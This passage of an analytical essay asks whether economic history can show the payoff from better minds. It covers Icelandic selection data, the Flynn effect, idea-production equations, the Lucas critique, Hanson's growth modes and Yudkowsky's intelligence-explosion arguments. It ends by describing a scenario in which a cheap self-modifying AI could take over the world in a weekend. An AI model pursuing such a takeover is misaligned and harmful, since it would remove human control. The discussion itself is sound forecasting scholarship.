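In twentieth-century Iceland, selection worked against the genetic variants associated with longer schooling. Kong, Frigge and colleagues studied 109,120 Icelanders in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017) and found that people with higher genetic scores for schooling had fewer children and had them later. The effect was stronger for women. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. This is about sixteen times as fast as the long-run rise in West Eurasia, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different scores.

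The total fall over those eighty years was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Kong and colleagues add that their score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, and that the full influence could be declining two or three times as fast. Meanwhile, Icelanders were spending more years in education and becoming much richer. Kari Stefansson, one of the study's leaders, said in a statement quoted by ZME Science that education levels had risen for decades despite the selection, because society controls the education system in which the genes have their effects.

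The pattern varies from place to place. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* cites studies from Norway, Finland, Sweden and elsewhere that found opposite relationships between education and family size for men and women. Projecting the Icelandic trend backwards or forwards is therefore risky. Within the period studied, though, the genetic change was tiny and in the wrong direction to help explain growth.

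### Did selection prepare England for industry?

Gregory Clark's case for selection rests on family size. He found in English wills from around 1600 that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were too few rich positions for all these children, so many moved down into ordinary trades. Clark argues that over several centuries this spread the habits of the successful, such as patience, hard work and skill with numbers and letters, through the whole population. He thinks families may have passed these habits on through example, genes or both.

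The wills are good evidence about who had children, but weaker evidence about which traits the children inherited. Geneticists estimate the effect of selection by multiplying how far parents differ from the average in some trait, counting each parent once for every surviving child, by the share of this difference that children inherit. If parents are a tenth of a standard deviation above average and children inherit half of this, the population gains 0.05 standard deviations per generation, or half a standard deviation in ten generations.

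So selection of this kind could in principle have had a noticeable effect by 1800. But the rate in this example is far above the long-run rates found in the ancient DNA, and Akbari and colleagues find almost no trend in the relevant scores over the past 2,000 years. Because their data come from people across a large region, a brief change in England alone remains possible, but supporting Clark's theory would require direct evidence of such a change.

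Other countries have also industrialised too quickly for selection to have prepared their people. South Korea went from poverty to high income in about two generations, which shows that people can learn to run a modern economy without centuries of inherited change. But South Koreans could import technology that others had invented, so we can't infer from their case what the first industrial country needed.

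Oded Galor and Omer Moav proposed a different kind of selection in a 2002 theoretical paper. In their model, some parents prefer to have many children and others prefer to invest more in each child. While most people are poor, the investing families earn more and raise more surviving children, so their preference spreads. The population becomes better educated, technology advances faster, and growth takes off. Once everybody is richer, the investing families have fewer children than the others.

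The Icelandic results fit this reversal, but they also fit the simpler explanation that long schooling delays parenthood. More importantly, the trait that spreads in Galor and Moav's model is a preference about families. Their theory could be entirely right without any child being born better able to learn. An inherited trait would then be one of the causes of industrialisation, but brain hardware, in the sense that matters here, would have stayed much the same.

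### Higher test scores, steady growth

IQ scores changed far faster in the twentieth century than any genetic score did. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, collected results from many countries and showed that each generation had scored higher than the one before, a pattern now known as the Flynn effect. Few people had noticed, because test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they issue a new version. In a 2015 paper, the psychologists Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. They estimated the average gain at about 2.8 points per decade.

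The trend leads to absurd conclusions if we treat it as an equally large rise in intelligence. An average person in 1900 would score around 70 by recent standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. In the Netherlands, young men's scores on one reasoning test rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. Flynn remarked in 1987 that the Dutch should have been having a cultural renaissance, but he found no sign of one.

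Flynn came to think that people had changed how they approached IQ test questions. When the psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed Central Asian peasants in the 1930s, many answered questions about categories and logic from their own practical experience. Flynn's favourite illustration was a question about what dogs and rabbits have in common. A modern child says that both are mammals, which earns full marks. A person who cares about how animals are used might say that dogs hunt rabbits, which is true but earns no marks. In Flynn's view, schooling and office work had made the first kind of answer normal.

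Psychologists have suggested many other causes, including better nutrition, fewer childhood infections, smaller families, less lead in the environment and more practice at tests. Iodised salt helped in places where the diet lacked iodine. The importance of each cause probably varied by country and decade.

The trend has since reversed in several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the test results of Norwegian conscripts, which rose for men born up to about 1975 and fell for those born later. They found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families have the most children cannot explain the pattern. Both the rise and the fall must have come from changes in the men's surroundings, not in their genes.

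General ability also probably rose less than the scores did. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a general factor that the tests share. If that factor had risen, results should have improved most on the tests that measure it best. The gains were uneven. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on a test of similarities, like the question about dogs and rabbits, but only about 2 points on arithmetic. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues compared several generations of test-takers in 2004 and concluded that a rise in the general factor could not account for the differences. The gains were real improvements in some kinds of abstract problem-solving, but a three-point rise in the average score does not mean that everybody became three points more intelligent.

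This partly explains why growth in the leading economies stayed at about 2% a year, but growth might not have sped up even if the gains had been fully general. Suppose that each extra point makes a worker 1% more productive. A gain of three points per decade then adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth in every year of the rise, so a steady rise in ability produces steady growth. This contribution would already be part of the 2%, and would overlap with what Jones attributes to schooling in his breakdown of US growth.

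The gains would have accelerated growth only if they also made researchers better at finding ideas, and other changes could have hidden this effect. At the rate that Fernald and Jones estimated, research effort becomes nearly eight times as large in fifty years, yet the economy's growth rate stayed about the same. A moderate improvement in the researchers could therefore also have had no visible effect on growth.

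Research may also depend on unusually able people, whose scores did not always rise. In Denmark and Spain, the largest gains were among low scorers, but in the United States, the scores of the most able schoolchildren rose too. It's uncertain how much intelligence rose, and among whom, so the missing acceleration is weak evidence about the returns to intelligence.

Of the causes of the Flynn effect, better nutrition and health come closest to improving the brain itself. A child who eats enough and avoids serious infection may grow a better brain, though she does not pass the improvement on genetically. Richer societies could afford to feed and protect their children, and some of those children became more productive adults. This is a modest exception to the claim that history contains no cognitive reinvestment, but the gains stop once children have the food and health they need.

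### Do writing and computers improve the mind?

If schooling has large effects, perhaps we shouldn't separate a brain from what it has learned. Damien Sullivan made this point about paper and computer chips in 1998. Most people cannot multiply 4,738 by 962 in their heads, but a ten-year-old can do it with a pencil and a method learned at school. On this view, the thinker is the child together with the pencil and the method. Such thinkers have been improving for thousands of years, using each improvement to make the next.

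Yudkowsky answered a similar objection in December 2008, during his debate with Hanson, by distinguishing five levels.

| Level | What it covers | What has improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Particular tasks, such as building a bridge | People working on the task |
| Knowledge | Facts about the world, such as how gravity works | Research and experience |
| Metaknowledge | Ways of finding things out, such as science and mathematics | Occasional major insights, and practice |
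| Cognition | The work of the brain's own circuits, such as seeing and remembering | Natural selection |
| Metacognition | Whatever builds and improves those circuits | Nothing much, since selection has worked in roughly the same way throughout |

(Psychologists use "metacognition" for thinking about one's own thoughts, which in this scheme would mostly belong under metaknowledge.)

Yudkowsky accepts that the first three levels have fed back into one another a great deal, and thinks this is why progress has been exponential or slightly faster. But none of that feedback reached cognition or metacognition. An AI that could rewrite its own code would connect the object level to metacognition, so better solutions would make the AI better at solving problems.

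He did not claim that this connection always produces rapid progress. His counterexample was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If engineers apply it to its own code, it becomes faster once. Applying it again achieves nothing, because the faster compiler makes the same improvements as the original.

Readers of the post objected that brains are not constant. Adults grow some new brain cells, and in blind people who read braille, the brain area that serves the fingers expands. Yudkowsky replied that by "constant brains" he meant "brains with constant adaptation-algorithms". A spam filter changes its settings every time a user marks a message as junk, so after a year it may behave very differently, but the rule that changes the settings is the same as on the first day. Similarly, learning braille rewires a brain according to rules that the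 learner was born with and cannot edit.

The reply draws a reasonable distinction that makes premise 2 more precise. People have never changed the rules by which their brains learn. Each generation also has to start again, because people can pass on knowledge only through years of teaching, while an AI could pass an improved learning method directly to its successors.

Another reader asked how clear the boundary between knowledge and cognition is, given that a computer stores its programs in the same way as its data. The boundary is blurred in people too. Fluent adults recognise written words quickly, automatically and without knowing how they do it. Yudkowsky classes processes with these features as cognition, yet people learn this one at school. If teaching can create new processes at that level, history does contain some evidence of what happens when people improve their own cognition.

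That evidence is hard to apply to better brains, because a tool improves only part of the work. Suppose a chemist spends half her time on calculations and half deciding what to try next. A computer that makes the calculations instant doubles her speed, and a faster computer adds nothing more. If most technology so far has helped with the parts of thinking that people could hand over to it, the parts that remained in the brain would have kept overall progress slow. Improving those parts might then have a much larger effect than improving the tools did.

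But the division of work between minds and tools is not fixed. Algebra sped up old calculations and also let people ask questions they could hardly have stated before. Writing and computer simulation may have done the same. The more tools change what people can think about, the more we can learn from the history of tools about the value of better minds.

Hanson replied to the five levels that almost anything looks new at one level of description and familiar at another. New channels of growth have opened up further channels before, and he thought what mattered was how similar those cases were to an AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky compared this reasoning to extrapolating the behaviour of a gas past the point at which it collapses into a black hole. But the comparison assumes what he needs to show. Physicists can use a tested theory to work out where the ordinary gas laws fail, while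 nobody has a comparable theory of minds for working out whether the old patterns of growth would fail once a mind could edit its own learning rules.

### How much of the premise is left

Premise 2 is false if it means literally that minds have not changed. A modern engineer can solve problems that no Neolithic farmer could, mostly because of what she has learned and the tools she has. The frequencies of many genetic variants have also changed, including some related to the brain.

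The narrower claim, that people's inherited ability to learn has stayed nearly constant, is well supported. There is no sign that it improved by enough, or at the right time, to explain the acceleration in growth that came with either farming or industry. I am more confident about industry, because the DNA record is much fuller for the past few thousand years than for the end of the ice age.

Step 3 of the argument needs a larger correction. People have turned the gains from thinking into better thinking, through food, schooling and tools, and in the long run this produced the growth that economists observe. But they have never redesigned the brain's machinery for learning. Whether this matters depends on how much of a mind's ability comes from that machinery. If two brains with different learning rules would end up with similar abilities after the same schooling and with the same tools,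 the past 10,000 years are a fair guide to improving minds, and Hanson's argument is stronger. If better rules would let a mind learn things that no amount of schooling can teach a human, Yudkowsky is right that the most important case is missing from the record.

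## Why can growth data not reveal the payoff from a better mind?

If people's inherited ability to learn stayed nearly constant while growth sped up, economists cannot use growth data to estimate the returns to greater intelligence. Similarly, a gardener who has always given her tomatoes one litre of water a day cannot learn from her records what two litres would do. More years of records at one litre would not help. Econometricians call this a failure of identification, meaning that the available data could not determine the value of a parameter even if they were perfectly accurate.

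While human brains stayed the same over the past ten thousand years, many other things changed, including the number of people and the stock of ideas. An equation helps show what we can and cannot learn from these changes.

### Adding quality of mind to the equation

In Kremer's simplest model, the effect of people's brains is part of g, research productivity per person. A more general idea production function gives quality of mind a term of its own:

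dA/dt = θ × q^σ × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and L is the number of researchers. q is the quality of their minds, with the ordinary human brain set to 1. θ (theta) covers everything else that affects research, such as laws, libraries and funding.

The exponents give the strength of each effect:

- λ (lambda) is the effect of more researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If they often duplicate one another's work, λ is lower.
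- φ (phi) is the effect of existing ideas. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy ones.
- σ (sigma) is the returns to quality, or how much faster discoveries come when minds improve.

Kremer's simplest model is the case in which λ and φ are both 1, and his g is θ × q^σ.

As long as q is 1, q^σ is also 1 whatever the value of σ, so σ doesn't affect anything the equation implies about the past. Changing the scale of q doesn't help. If the human brain counted as 100, q^σ would be 10 with σ = 0.5 and 10 billion with σ = 5, but a value of θ a billion times smaller in the second case would cancel the difference. We can estimate the product θ × q^σ from the data, but not how much each factor contributes.

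Imagine two worlds, one with σ = 0.5 and one with σ = 5. They have had the same population, the same inventions in the same years and the same economic growth since the first farms, so nobody could tell them apart from their growth records. If q then doubles in both, discoveries come 1.4 times as fast as before in the first world (2 to the power 0.5) and 32 times as fast in the second (2 to the power 5).

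Brains may have changed slightly since farming began, and in principle a slight change would be enough to estimate σ, but the growth data are too rough to show its effect. Suppose q rose by 5% over those ten thousand years. Discovery would have sped up by about 2.5% with σ = 0.5 and by 28% with σ = 5. Even the larger effect would be undetectable, because population growth increased 27-fold between the first sixteen centuries AD and the 1960s, while printing, schooling and trade changed θ by unknown amounts. Kremer's model is also off by a factor of six on population density in the Americas.

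Economists explaining past growth therefore lose little by leaving q out. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the case for very fast growth with an equation that includes research investment and existing technology but has no term for quality of mind. The paper lists uncertainty about the economic value of superhuman abilities among the reasons not to be highly confident in such growth.

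### When better ideas produce better minds

In the two imaginary worlds, somebody improved minds once. With cognitive reinvestment, new ideas would keep improving them. The simplest assumption is that q rises in proportion to A, so that each 1% advance in ideas makes minds 1% better. Let L stay fixed and let φ be −2, which is close to estimates for the US economy if λ is 1. Putting A in place of q, and collecting the constants into c, gives

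dA/dt = c × A^σ × A^(−2) = c × A^(σ − 2)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(σ − 3)

If σ is below 3, the exponent is negative and growth slows as ideas accumulate. At exactly 3, growth is steady. Above 3, growth speeds up and A reaches infinity at a finite date, as population did in Kremer's simplest model. The table shows how many years A would take to double if growth started at 1% a year.

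| Returns to quality (σ) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (better minds add nothing) | 233 | 1,867 | 14,933 |
| 0.5 | 186 | 1,054 | 5,961 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |

With σ = 5, all the doublings together take only 50 years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but growth could become extremely fast first. Every row of the table fits the same history up to the day reinvestment begins.

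The assumption that q rises in proportion to A is also a guess. If a 1% advance in ideas improved minds by only 0.5%, growth would accelerate only if σ were above 6. Nobody has ever used ideas to redesign the brain, so this conversion cannot be estimated from the growth record either. The philosopher David Chalmers combines the two unknowns in his "proportionality thesis", which holds that if one system is more intelligent than another by some amount, the systems it can design will be more intelligent by the same amount. Yudkowsky quotes the thesis as a statement of the central question.

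### Lucas and the Phillips curve

If σ is unknown, a pattern that has held for centuries may still fail once minds improve. Robert Lucas's warning about statistical patterns came from a dispute over inflation. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages had risen faster in years when unemployment was low. Many economists came to treat this relation, the Phillips curve, as evidence that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But in the 1970s, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

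In 1976 Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, showed how such a pattern could be reliable for years and still be useless for choosing a policy. In his model, a supplier sees the price of her own product rise but doesn't know whether demand for it has increased or all prices are going up. She produces more only to the extent that she thinks it is the former. Output is therefore above normal when inflation is higher than people expected:

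output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5, and inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everybody expects 2%. In a year when inflation happens to be 4%, output is 1% above normal. A statistician who studies data from this period will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point of extra output. The government then raises inflation to 4% every year. Once people expect 4%, the difference in the brackets is zero and output is back to normal.

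The statistician could not have discovered this from the old data, because expected inflation had stayed at 2%. Its effect was a constant that she couldn't separate from normal output, just as q^σ can't be separated from θ while brains stay the same.

Lucas was writing about people who change their plans when a policy changes, whereas Yudkowsky applies the warning to a change in how well people (or machines) can think. This extension is reasonable because in both cases a relation depends on something that used to be constant. But we cannot infer from the warning which way the relation will change, and Lucas's own examples include changes in both directions.

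With the Phillips curve, the extra output disappeared. But Lucas found that the usual forecasts of how much tax credits increase machinery purchases were probably too low. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of a credit as if firms believed it was permanent. Firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy machines while it lasts. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as their method would predict, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this somewhat.

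To predict the direction, Lucas needed a theory of how suppliers and firms make decisions. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team pulled out a control rod in steps, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off. Before one more pull of twelve inches, Fermi predicted that the radiation would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Someone with only a graph of the earlier steps would have expected another plateau, but Fermi understood how neutrons set off further reactions. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands minds well enough to make such a precise prediction about them.

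A better theory may not solve the problem. After Lucas, economists tried to base their models on "deep" parameters, such as people's preferences, which were supposed to stay the same when policies changed. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, questioned whether these parameters are stable, and noted that economists had done relatively little to test how much Lucas's critique matters in practice. Similarly, even if somebody measured σ for a mind slightly better than ours, it might be quite different for a mind a thousand times better.

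Lucas did not deny that the old models made good short-term forecasts. Economists can likewise use past growth to forecast next year's growth if the minds doing the research do not change much.

### Moore's Law with faster engineers

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem by recounting a 2001 conversation with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had extended Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, far into the future. His chart marked when a $1,000 computer would match a human brain, when it would be a thousand times as powerful, and when it would be a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked why the trend should continue at the same pace once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that those minds would keep the trend going.

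Yudkowsky thought that this had cause and effect the wrong way round. Chips improve because engineers work out how to improve them, so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's Law. His illustration is the sum from his 1996 message, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last because the engineers run on the computers they design. This time the first doubling takes 18 months instead of two years:

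18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Computers would become infinitely fast after three years only if every doubling took the same amount of thinking. Yudkowsky himself points out that the chip manufacturer Intel has put in exponentially more hours of research over time, which suggests that each doubling takes more work than the last. The next table, also an illustration, shows how much this could matter.

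| Work needed for each new doubling, compared with the last | Months for successive doublings | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, … | 36 months |
| 41% more | 18, 12.7, 9, … | About 61 months |
| Twice as much | 18, 18, 18, … | No limit |
| Three times as much | 18, 27, 40.5, … | No limit |

If the work needed to improve chips doubles with each generation, Moore's Law continues exactly as before. Kurzweil needed this to be true, and in an unprepared answer he seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as minds became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. He added that if the difficulty increased fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have kept up exponential progress.

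That is true of a fixed number of engineers, but the number was not fixed. If the work had doubled each time, companies could still have kept to the 18-month schedule by doubling their research staff every 18 months. Whether they did so is a question that data can answer. Yudkowsky reports that Intel's research effort grew more slowly than the power of its chips, which would put chips somewhere in the first two rows. (Carl Shulman's way of putting this was that Intel does not employ 343 million people.)

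An engineer who thinks twice as fast can do the work of two ordinary engineers, one task after the other, so economists can use growth data on the value of extra engineers to estimate a rough minimum for the value of speed. They cannot do this for an engineer who has better ideas, because there is no similar way to equate better ideas with a number of extra engineers.

Yudkowsky has several reservations about the sum. He says people "might not believe this as a quantitative estimate", and allows that progress might not follow even roughly the same curve before it reached physical limits. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much in an intelligence explosion. The speed at which a processor carries out successive steps had barely improved since 2004, and he did not expect an AI to wait for new chip factories. He expects better algorithms to be worth more than speed, noting that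 the dominant species on Earth "is not the one that evolved the fastest neurons". He also accepts that slow equipment could hold back fast thinkers. People could invest in faster equipment, but building it would take time too.

He still maintains that research would go faster, and defends this with an extreme case. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks it should be physically possible to speed up thinking a million times. At that speed, a year of thought would take 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass in less than 21 hours. It is hard to believe that such researchers would still need 18 months to design their next computer. This is a good argument against extending Moore's Law by the calendar alone, but it doesn't estimate σ for minds that are better rather than faster.

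### Why missing evidence supports neither side

Every value of σ fits the growth record equally well, so the record gives no reason to prefer one value to another. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that σ is above 3 should still think so after studying ten thousand years of economic growth.

Yudkowsky sometimes makes a stronger claim, that history rules out most of the regular growth curves that would not lead to an explosion. His evidence includes human evolution and chess programs, where the thinkers did change, so the claim could be right. But it does not follow from economic growth, which fits the slow rows of the first table as well as the fast ones.

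A better argument for his side is that a new way to invest cannot make people's best result worse, since they can always ignore it. How much it improves that result depends on σ. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 100 units. Each researcher costs one unit, and twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. Spending all 100 units on better minds would double the quality of everybody's mind, and smaller sums would buy proportionally smaller improvements. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory should spend nothing on better minds, because hiring is always a better use of the money. If σ is 5, it should spend about two-thirds of its budget on them. It would then have 33 researchers instead of 100, but would make more than four times as many discoveries.

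Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning to argue that Hanson's model of an em economy was bound to underestimate future growth because it leaves out better minds. Hanson replied that every model has to leave out important factors, and that leaving one out did not mean he thought it negligible. Yudkowsky is right that the model underestimates growth, at least for a single investor who chooses well, but the error could be anywhere from zero to enormous. The model could instead overestimate growth if rival firms or countries used better minds to harm one another.

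More recent work on AI has the same gap. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines a standard growth model in which AI labour is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. It calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because the AI systems do more work without becoming more intelligent. It treats this as a lower bound, since the systems could also choose to work on their own intelligence, and says that "actually modelling an intelligence explosion" remains to be done.

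Hanson distrusts quantities like q and σ for a different reason. In 2008 he argued that people should test new abstractions on familiar cases with plenty of data before applying them to the distant future. This is sensible advice, and quality of mind is hard to measure. But a forecaster who leaves q out and extends the old trend still assumes either that minds will stay as they are or that better ones would make no difference.

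### What the growth record does fix

Unlike q, the number of researchers and the stock of ideas have both changed a great deal, so growth data do contain evidence about λ and φ. If ideas grow at a steady rate while research effort keeps rising, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In terms of the equation,

λ ÷ (1 − φ) = growth rate of ideas ÷ growth rate of research effort

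Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for the US economy from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a third of 1%. Jones assumed about the same ratio in his breakdown of American growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this kind of ratio the "returns to research" and says the evidence on its size in software is inconclusive.

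The data fix this ratio, λ/(1 − φ), much better than they fix λ and φ separately. If λ is 1, φ is about −2.1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4 for λ and 2.4 for 1 − φ, which gives nearly the same ratio, 0.31. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, for models of AI research, that the level of technology has no natural unit, so the data give the separate exponents only up to a common scale but give certain ratios directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also counts AI systems as a number of "effective researchers", so any advantage in quality has to enter through the rate at which it converts AI systems into effective researchers.

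We cannot infer σ from the ratio of 0.32, but we can calculate how large it would have to be for growth to accelerate with a fixed number of researchers whose minds improve in proportion to technology. Growth accelerates only if σ is greater than 1 − φ, which is about 3.1 if λ is 1 and 2.4 if λ is 3/4. In either case, doubling the quality of the researchers' minds would have to raise research output by more than having about nine times as many researchers would (2 to the power 1 ÷ 0.32 is 8.7).

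Thinking twice as fast is worth at least twice as many researchers, but it might not be worth nine times as many. Speed alone could still lead to an explosion if it increased about ninefold each time technology doubled. Computer chips have improved much faster than that relative to technology in general, which is why the Moore's Law calculation can produce an explosion when the wider economy might not if minds improve only in step with technology. But the calculation treats research as only thinking, and a chemist who thinks nine times as fast still has to wait for her reactions to finish.

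## Can past accelerations forecast an AI transition anyway?

Robin Hanson makes a forecast that doesn't require the missing evidence. Farming and industry had different causes, but he estimates that each made the world economy grow more than a hundred times faster than before. If another jump of that kind is coming, we could estimate how fast the economy will grow afterwards without knowing what will cause it. An insurer can similarly estimate the number of house fires next year without knowing how any of them will start, though she has thousands of past fires to go on.

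### Growth as a series of jumps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides economic history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at roughly regular intervals. Hanson used 54 estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from DeLong's series. For the earliest dates he substituted newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

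His simplest model adds several quantities that each grow exponentially at their own rate. Suppose a hunting economy of size 1,000 doubles every 200,000 years, and a farming economy of size 1 doubles every 900 years. For thousands of years farming hardly affects the total, but after about ten doublings, or 9,000 years, farming is as large as hunting. From then on the whole economy grows at nearly the farming rate.

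A sum of four such terms fits the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola, the kind of curve Kremer's simplest model produces, has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson's model fits better partly because it has eight adjustable numbers, a size and a growth rate for each term, while a hyperbola has two or three.

One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three modes, in which transitions can be sudden or gradual:

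output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. If a is 1, output is the sum of the two. If a is large, output is close to the larger of the two, so the economy switches suddenly when y overtakes x. If a is close to 0, the change is very gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better methods.

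| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

The top row gives the growth of the largest animal brains, because Hanson thought this was the relevant kind of growth before the human population began to spread. The bottom row gives how fast the industrial part of the economy grows in the model. The whole economy was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote, because in this version industry had not yet finished taking over.

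Hanson then assumed that the next speedup would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speedups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

To estimate the date, Hanson assumed that each mode multiplies world output by a similar amount before the next one replaces it. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred under hunting, and again under farming. It had already grown by more than that under industry, so by this method the transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. In one of his illustrations, people first notice the new mode in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In the final version of the paper, from December 2000, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

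### How precise is the forecast?

The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends on Hanson's choice of model. A sum of four exponentials fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. With that model, the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Hanson's range was one month to four years when he first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998).

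The forecast also depends on guesses about prehistory. Before Hanson replaced the oldest population figures, he produced a table with two prehistoric modes, which had doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years. The speedup between them is only about tenfold, and if the next speedup were that size, the economy would double about every seven months.

Even if the speedups in the final table are right and the next one comes from the same distribution, it has only a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the three. Without the row for animal brains, which measures something other than output, two speedups remain and the chance drops to one in three.

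Hanson fitted both versions to data up to 1900 and compared their predictions with the twentieth century, when world output grew 37-fold. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the version he preferred predicted 22-fold. His preferred version can also be tested against the decades since he wrote. In it, the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020, so the economy should then have been growing at the average of their two rates, about 5.5% a year. Actual growth in the years before the pandemic was between 3% and 4%.

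Other people have extrapolated accelerating trends and been wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Hanson's method is more careful because it allows long periods of steady growth, but it still assumes that the jumps have something in common. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, asks why anyone should expect two transitions in all of human history to be the start of a series. Ege Erdil replied that we can't assume present growth will continue forever either, so any forecast needs some model. Karnofsky takes a similar position in Cold Takes. He sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern, but thinks Hanson's extrapolation is reasonable as a best guess.

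Both replies are fair. Growth has jumped before, so a forecaster should not dismiss another jump as impossible, but we can't tell from the historical record whether the economy would then double in weeks or in years.

### Fast growth from copied minds

Hanson has a separate argument for rapid growth that doesn't extrapolate from past jumps. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* takes a standard growth model and adds machines that can do any job a person can. The machines might be ordinary AI programs or ems, which he then called uploads, and none has to be more intelligent than a person.

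In the model, output depends on technology, labour, computers and other capital such as factories. Each input has an exponent that gives its importance. For instance, an exponent of 0.25 for labour means that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. If output grows steadily,

growth of output = (t + h × n + c × p) ÷ (1 − k − c)

where

- t is the growth rate of general technology, 1% a year;
- n is the growth rate of the human population, 1.5% a year, and h is the exponent on human labour;
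- p is the rate at which computers become cheaper, about 35% a year if prices halve every two years, and c is the exponent on computers;
- k is the exponent on other capital, 0.5.

Before machines can replace people, h is 0.25 and c is 0.02. The top of the fraction is about 2.1% and the bottom is 0.48, so output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines do the work, firms can buy labour in the form of computers. Labour's exponent moves from h to c, making h 0 and c 0.27. The top rises to about 10.4% and the bottom falls to 0.23, so output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

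Growth increases tenfold for two reasons. The numerator becomes five times as large because the cost of a worker now halves every two years, whereas the number of human workers could grow only as fast as the population. The denominator shrinks by about half because firms turn extra output into extra workers, which restores the feedback in Kremer's model.

The result holds under some changes to the assumptions. If customers insist on human beings for some services, so that h falls only to 0.05, output doubles every 27 months. If technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed rate, a much smaller shift of work to machines can produce growth that accelerates without limit. Hanson left this version out of his main results because he wanted conservative estimates. But he also assumed that firms can build any number of machines instantly, which overstates growth.

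Wages in the model fall along with the price of computers and could drop below what a person needs to live on. People could still become much richer if they owned enough of the capital.

Copying adds workers without improving their minds, so the argument from unchanged brains doesn't count against this forecast. Growth data also provide realistic values for several of the exponents. But firms have never been able to copy a worker, so the main assumption comes from economic theory. Hanson's two arguments don't confirm each other very well. In the paper on machine intelligence, he cited an early median forecast from his historical study that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He warned that the uncertainty was large, and the date has passed without such a change.

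### One new factor among dozens

Yudkowsky expects far more from AI systems that can redesign themselves than from copied workers. Hanson gave his fullest answer on this point in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), where he describes Yudkowsky's scenario as one in which a cheap, unnoticed AI, perhaps in somebody's basement, becomes able to take over the world in something like a weekend because it can change its own mental architecture.

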